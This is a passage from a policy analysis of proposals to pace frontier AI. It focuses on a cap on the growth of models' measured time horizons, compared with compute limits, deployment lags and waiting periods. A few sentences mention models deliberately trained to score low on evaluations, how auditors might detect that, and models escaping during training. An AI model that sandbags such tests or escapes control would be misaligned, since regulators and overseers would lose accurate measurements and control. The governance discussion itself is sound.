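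A ratio cap based on software tasks would miss gains in abilities that are hard to score, such as research judgment, even if the tasks were longer. Suppose one new model doubles its predecessor's horizon on tasks with checkable answers, but its research judgment is just as poor. Another has the same horizon as its predecessor but can choose good research questions for the first time. The second model might speed up AI development far more, yet its ratio would be 1. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so a regulator would have reason to track those results separately.

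### Deciding about a model nobody can measure

The strictest way to handle a model beyond the range of the suite is to treat it as over the limit until someone shows otherwise. Developers would then have a strong reason to help pay for longer tasks. But more than six months passed between METR's warning in May and its report on TH2 in November. If the law had blocked every model too strong for TH1.1 to measure during that time, developers could not have released any stronger model, even one only slightly better than those already on sale. A cap of 2 every six months would have allowed one doubling over the same period.

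Exempting models that outgrow the task suite until better tasks exist would leave their growth uncapped. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would grow about 3.2-fold in six months. The cap would also lapse just when models became too capable for the tests to measure, and developers would benefit whenever an evaluator fell behind.

A narrower presumption seems better than either of these. Evaluators could run the new model and the reference model on the hardest tasks available and compare the results. If the new model was at most slightly better, it could go ahead without a measured horizon. If it was clearly better and evaluators couldn't tell by how much, the law would presume a breach, which the developer could try to disprove with additional tasks. This would have let minor updates through in the summer of 2026. It would work less well if both models solved nearly every task, because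 two models with perfect scores could still be very different. The presumption would then have to apply to both small and large improvements.

Any of these rules would work better if evaluators extended the task suite before they needed to. With a 27-hour reference model, enforcing a cap of 2 requires reliable measurements up to 54 hours. At the current pace, the best models would reach about 270 hours by November 2027, and the suite would then need to cover 540 hours.

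### The cost of longer tasks

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of timing people on 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Two attempts per task would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting task design. That comes to a little over $300 an hour. The table applies the same rate to the longer tasks that a cap of 2 would need.

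| Task length | One attempt, in full-time work | Two attempts at 50 tasks | Cost of the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 4 days | 3,200 hours | $1 million |
| 54 hours | 7 days | 5,400 hours | $1.7 million |
| 270 hours | 7 weeks | 27,000 hours | $8 million |
| 540 hours | 3 months | 54,000 hours | $17 million |

The real cost would probably be higher. People succeeded in about half of their attempts at the longer tasks in METR's original suite, and only successful attempts are used to estimate a task's length. Getting two usable times per task might therefore take four attempts, which would double every figure in the last two columns.

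Even $34 million is little compared with what leading developers spend on their models, so a law could charge them a fee to cover it. Time is a more serious obstacle. If one attempt takes three months, the best models' horizons will have grown by about 80% before the first person finishes. Evaluators would have to start timing people on tasks long before any model could do them, without knowing which tasks would turn out to be useful. They could save time by asking experts to estimate the lengths, but when METR checked such estimates, it found that one in five was wrong by more than a factor of four.

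Longer tasks may also measure something different from shorter ones. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each action depends on the one before. But a team can divide a month-long software project into parts, and doing so may even help. Very few tasks that take a year of work are a single piece, and she suggests that many large projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

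If so, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Some copies of the model would plan and divide the work, and others would carry it out. Cotra doubts this would work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, since AI models can keep far more detailed records than human teams would bother with. Horizons could then rise sharply without a matching gain in skill.

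One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task by how long it would take a large team instead of one person. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, the two times are nearly the same, so the change would hardly affect METR's past results. For longer tasks, it could change whether a model passes. Suppose an 80-hour task would take a team 60 hours, and a 640-hour task would take a team 120 hours because its members could work on many parts at once. Moving from the first task to the second would give a ratio of 8 by one person's time but only 2 by the team's. Timing a team would take fewer weeks than timing one person, but evaluators would have to pay every member, and the result would depend on how well the team worked together.

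## Proposals to pace frontier AI and where a horizon cap would fit

In 2026, AI companies and independent researchers proposed several ways of "pacing" frontier AI, which means delaying the point at which AI reaches a given level of capability. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. The proposals limit different quantities, but none limits the ratio between two models' time horizons. Measuring long horizons is slow and expensive, so a cap on that ratio would be worth using only if it did something that simpler rules can't.

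### What each proposal limits

An early proposal, from 2023, limited compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It set a worldwide target of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which would let the largest training run grow by a factor of about 1.58 annually. The limit for 2022 was 10^24 operations, and it would not have reached the amount used for GPT-4 until 2029. One objection was that the available computing power would stay well above the limit, so anyone who broke it could leap ahead. Another reader suggested limiting the yearly improvement in average benchmark scores instead, which would also cover gains from better algorithms.

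In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a note for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson (2025) recommends that a company pause if it makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the reason. Software progress is the reduction in the compute needed for a given capability that comes from better algorithms and data. The company could continue if it had strong protections, such as security that would stop a government from stealing its models. Another suggested protection is a development speed limit, under which the company would work out how fast it could safely improve its AI and promise not to go faster, unless keeping the promise would put it behind a demonstrably less cautious rival. Davidson gives no number for this limit.

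The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, has four options for the US government:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, perhaps 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results. That would leave 5% for making models more capable.
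- A lag, so that companies could use a model for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier.
- A limit on risk, as estimated by outside assessors. The example is a 1% chance per month of a catastrophe such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

Fixed compute shares add most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak, and the group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety. The lag has more effect at high capability levels. The group considers a well-run risk limit the best option in principle, but such a limit depends on the assessors' judgment, and companies would pressure them to find their models safe.

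In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed a simpler version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, auditors would check the figures, and at most 15% of the compute could go to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that if this began in January 2027, it would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

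In a September essay, Amodei called for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of AI progress and on common safety standards. His November essay was more specific. He proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and that a new model can still do safety and security work during the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day period could get longer over time.

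*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that applying the 60–90 day wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had compared the proposal in Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks slowing to 85 km/h would have been a more accurate comparison.

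### The closest anyone has come to a horizon ratio

No law or company policy appears to use a horizon ratio either. The AI Futures Project lists many quantities a pacing rule could target, including chip supply, human researchers, public releases and measured capabilities. A horizon ratio would fit under measured capabilities, but the group doesn't suggest one. For monitoring, it prefers something like the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's threshold for faster progress is also based on overall capabilities.

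*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) gives two possible definitions of a deployment lag. Under the first, a company could use only models that are at least X months old for AI research. Under the second, it could use only models that are no more capable than those it trained X months ago. If capability were measured by time horizon, the second definition would be a ratio cap with k set to 1, applied to research use instead of release.

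Horizons also give a common scale for comparing waits of different lengths. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow by about 9% in 14 days, by 46% to 77% in 60 to 90 days, and 5.7-fold in nine months. If Anthropic is improving at that pace, its current 14-day wait means that its newest model has a horizon about 9% longer than the models that do its research.

### When a cap can act

Evaluators can measure a model's time horizon only after there is a model to test. A cap can therefore block the model's release or its use inside the company, but it can't prevent the training run unless someone predicts the model's time horizon.

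| Rule | Quantity it limits | When it can first act |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 target | Compute for one training run | Before training |
| Compute shares | Compute for capabilities research | Before training |
| Risk limit | Risk forecast by assessors | Before training |
| Lag or waiting period | Age of the models that do AI research | After training, before research use |
| Davidson's warning sign | Pace of software progress | After about 6 to 18 months of fast progress |
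| Ratio cap | Growth in the time horizon | After training and at least one to two weeks of tests |

A ratio cap takes effect only after the company has paid for the training and learned how to repeat it. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes a similar objection to rules that only block dangerous deployments, since someone could steal a company's new algorithms even if it never deployed the model. Waiting until a model is clearly dangerous before slowing development also leaves little margin for error, because the methods for slowing it may work less well than expected.

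How much the delay matters depends on which danger the cap is meant to prevent. A test after training comes too late to stop a model from being stolen or escaping during training. If the worry is that a new model will speed up the development of its successor, most of the harm would come from using the model, so a test after training but before research use could still prevent it. The cap would then have to apply to internal use, because a company can gain a great deal from a model it never releases.

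Evaluators could also test unfinished versions during training and stop the run when the ratio got close to k. But a full test takes at least a week or two, and the model would keep improving unless training paused for each test. An unfinished model may also do badly on long tasks simply because the company hasn't yet trained it to use tools.

### Predicting a horizon from compute

A company knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to turn this into a predicted horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for how good the algorithms are:

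h = F(A · C)

Here h is the 50% horizon, C is training compute and A is the algorithm factor. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, and that compute for experiments is the main constraint. Under a standard economic model of research, the growth rate of A then settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute.

Between 2019 and 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Given the assumptions, this can be true only if F is a power law, so that multiplying effective compute by a given number always multiplies the horizon by the same amount. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total research compute, it follows that:

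growth rate of h = c × growth rate of research compute

The ratio of two models' time horizons is the ratio of their compute raised to the power c, a constant that comes from past data. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the different sizes within each family differ in compute but have the same algorithms. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and also measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A power law is a straight line on a chart with both axes logarithmic. One slope for both families and all the benchmarks explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting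 level. Correcting for the larger Llama models having too little training data for their size raised this to 95%.

The slope was about 0.454, so with the same algorithms, ten times the compute would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon would take 4.6 times the compute. But the data covered only two model families, and the line levelled off somewhat at the top. If the levelling off is real, extra compute lengthens horizons less and less, and a compute limit would slow their growth more than the simple model predicts.

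The researchers also compared OpenAI's horizons with its total research compute from 2018 to 2025. The two grew at nearly the same rate, so c is close to 1. This is higher than 0.454 because a company that expands its compute also runs more experiments and finds better algorithms. The next table uses both numbers to convert a compute limit into a horizon ratio.

| Permitted growth in research compute per year | Horizon ratio if algorithms keep improving (c = 1) | Horizon ratio if algorithms stay the same |
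|---|---|---|
| 1.58-fold (0.2 orders of magnitude) | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2-fold | 2 | 1.4 |
| 4-fold | 4 | 1.9 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 2.8 |

If the model is right, a ratio cap of 2 every six months would be about as strict as letting research compute grow fourfold a year. The 2023 target would be much stricter, with horizons doubling only every 18 months. However, that target covered only training runs, so a company could have kept expanding its experiments, and its horizons would then have grown faster than the table implies.

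A fixed limit on the share of compute that goes to research delays progress once, while a ratio cap limits growth for as long as it applies. In the sample disclosure in Larsen and Dean's proposal, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Cutting this to 15% would reduce research compute by a factor of 4.3, or 2.1 doublings. If the company's total compute doubled every seven months, about the pace implied for OpenAI, research compute would return to its old level after about 15 months, and horizons could then grow as fast as before.

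### Where the prediction breaks down

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that compute, not research labour, limits progress in algorithms. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms ever faster without more compute. They acknowledge that the model applies only until such a process begins.

They also sketch a version in which progress depends on both labour and compute. With human staff growing 1.6-fold a year, as at OpenAI, halving the growth of compute would slow horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% when labour is left out. Labour matters more if AI can do the research. With their numbers, a compute limit of 1.58-fold a year gives a yearly horizon ratio of about 1.5 when research labour grows 1.6-fold, but about 2.6 when it grows tenfold. This simplifies by treating AI labour as equivalent to human labour, but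 it shows how the same compute limit could come to allow faster horizon growth.

This already seems to be happening. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, probably mostly because of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the measured speed-up as 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Companies can also change how they use their compute. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* attributes the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, and predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable part of compute spending. Horizons used to grow about threefold a year and now grow about tenfold, so their logarithmic growth rate has roughly doubled. If c were constant, the logarithmic growth rate of compute would have had to double too.

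Predictions for single models are even less certain. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at the end of that year, and the middle 60% of her forecast ran from about 15 to 40 hours. The top of that range is 2.7 times the bottom, and by March she thought the whole forecast was much too low. With errors that large, it would be unfair for a regulator to forbid a training run just because its predicted ratio was 2.2 and the cap was 2. But the regulator could use the prediction to decide which runs to watch closely and when to book evaluators.

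### Testing models before release

For a cap to work, evaluators have to test models before the public can use them. METR has done this with models such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes. Testing an unreleased model takes more work than testing a public one, because METR first has to set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar behaviour in the company's software. In theory the main runs take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because the software or a task breaks.

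The horizon test takes at least one to two weeks. That could use up Anthropic's whole 14-day wait, so the company might start using a model for research before anyone knew its horizon. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for the test, a review of suspicious runs and perhaps a second opinion.

METR's current practices don't suit a legal rule. It doesn't cover every model, and it publishes a time horizon only once the model is public and METR trusts the estimate. A law would need an evaluator that is required to test every model the law covers and can report to the regulator in confidence.

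Leaving out unreleased models can change estimates of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 times to 1.9. A cap that covered only public models would also let a company keep a much stronger model for its own research.

To enforce a horizon cap inside a company, a regulator would need to know that nobody had hidden a model. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies can evade almost any limit on research by using unmonitored compute. This applies to waiting periods as well as compute caps. It would also apply to a horizon cap, because a company could train a second model and never submit it for testing. A horizon cap would therefore still need most of the compute auditing that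 a compute limit requires, in addition to the time-horizon tests.

Companies could also train a model to score low deliberately. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks and having AI auditors check whether the company's work included training it to score low.

### A binding limit

The best argument for a binding cap on the horizon ratio is that it applies to results. A company can respond to a compute limit by finding better algorithms, and to a lag by getting more out of its older models. If either produced a model with five times its predecessor's horizon, the ratio would still be 5. A binding cap would therefore be most useful if AI began to improve itself quickly, because compute would then be a much worse guide to how capable the next model would be.

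A fixed number also leaves officials less discretion. The AI Futures Project worries that a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove an assessor was biased. A ratio cap wouldn't remove this danger, because someone would still have to choose the tasks and check suspicious runs. But they could make most of those choices before seeing any results.

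The main problem with a horizon cap is that it depends on a poor measurement. With errors as large as those assumed earlier for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, a cap of 2 would sometimes block models that complied and allow models that didn't. There might also be no usable measurement for the strongest models, because the tasks can become too easy for them. A binding limit on compute has neither problem, so it seems the better first choice as long as compute still predicts progress reasonably well.

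### A trigger for closer review

Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so it needs a measure such as a horizon ratio to define "significantly". Without one, a company could describe each new model as a minor update, or could have to wait 90 days after a trivial one. The wait could apply whenever the ratio of a new model's measured time horizon to that of the best model six months earlier is above a set number.

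Errors matter less here because a false alarm causes only a delay and some extra tests, so the threshold could be low. On the earlier assumptions, a developer could prove compliance with a cap of 2 only if the measured ratio was below 1.27. A trigger at that ratio would catch nearly every model that had really doubled the horizon, but also many that had improved much less. That would be hard to defend as a ban, but it seems acceptable as a reason to wait two months and look more closely. If a model was too strong for the tasks, the review could go ahead without a ratio.

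The wait could also depend on the size of the step. If a company had to wait 90 days for each doubling, a ratio of 1.5 would require 53 days and a ratio of 3 would require 143. Overestimating the ratio by a factor of 1.57 would then add about two months, which would still hurt the company, but less than a ban.

Anthropic's early-warning threshold for faster progress shows how evaluators can disagree about whether a trigger has been met. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. The answer depended heavily on the method. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different analysis choices, and was 1.4 times when it included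 models from all developers. A trigger based on horizons would lead to similar disputes unless the rule fixed the method in advance and an outside evaluator applied it.

### A check on other limits

A regulator that limits compute needs a way to tell whether AI progress is slowing. The AI Futures Project recommends measuring capabilities regularly and changing the compute shares in response. A benchmark index would avoid the cost of timing people on long tasks, but time horizons are easier to explain to a legislature, and the compute model predicts a specific ratio.

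Suppose the law lets research compute double each year. With c at 1, horizons should also double each year. If they grow fourfold, something other than compute is driving progress, or the company is using more compute than it admits. With the measurement error assumed earlier, the range for a measured ratio of 4 has a lower end of about 2.5, which is still above the predicted 2, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The gap between the predicted and measured ratios would be evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development, so the model's assumption about software is useful here even if it turns out to be wrong.

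Monitoring can also tolerate missing data that would make a binding rule unworkable. If METR skips a model or a result comes late, the regulator can still estimate the trend from other models, and errors in individual horizons partly average out. Because no release depends on the model's measured horizon, a company has less reason to dispute each task, though it might still want low scores if high ones led to tighter compute limits.

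Monitoring doesn't slow growth by itself, and it takes months to show whether a limit is working. Under the twofold limit, horizons should grow by a factor of 1.2 in three months. If they kept growing at the November 2026 pace, the factor would be 1.8, and measurement error could explain the difference. After six months, horizons would have grown by a factor of about 3.2 instead of 1.4, a gap too large for measurement error to explain. A regulator comparing just two models would therefore need about six months to find out that its compute limit wasn't working.
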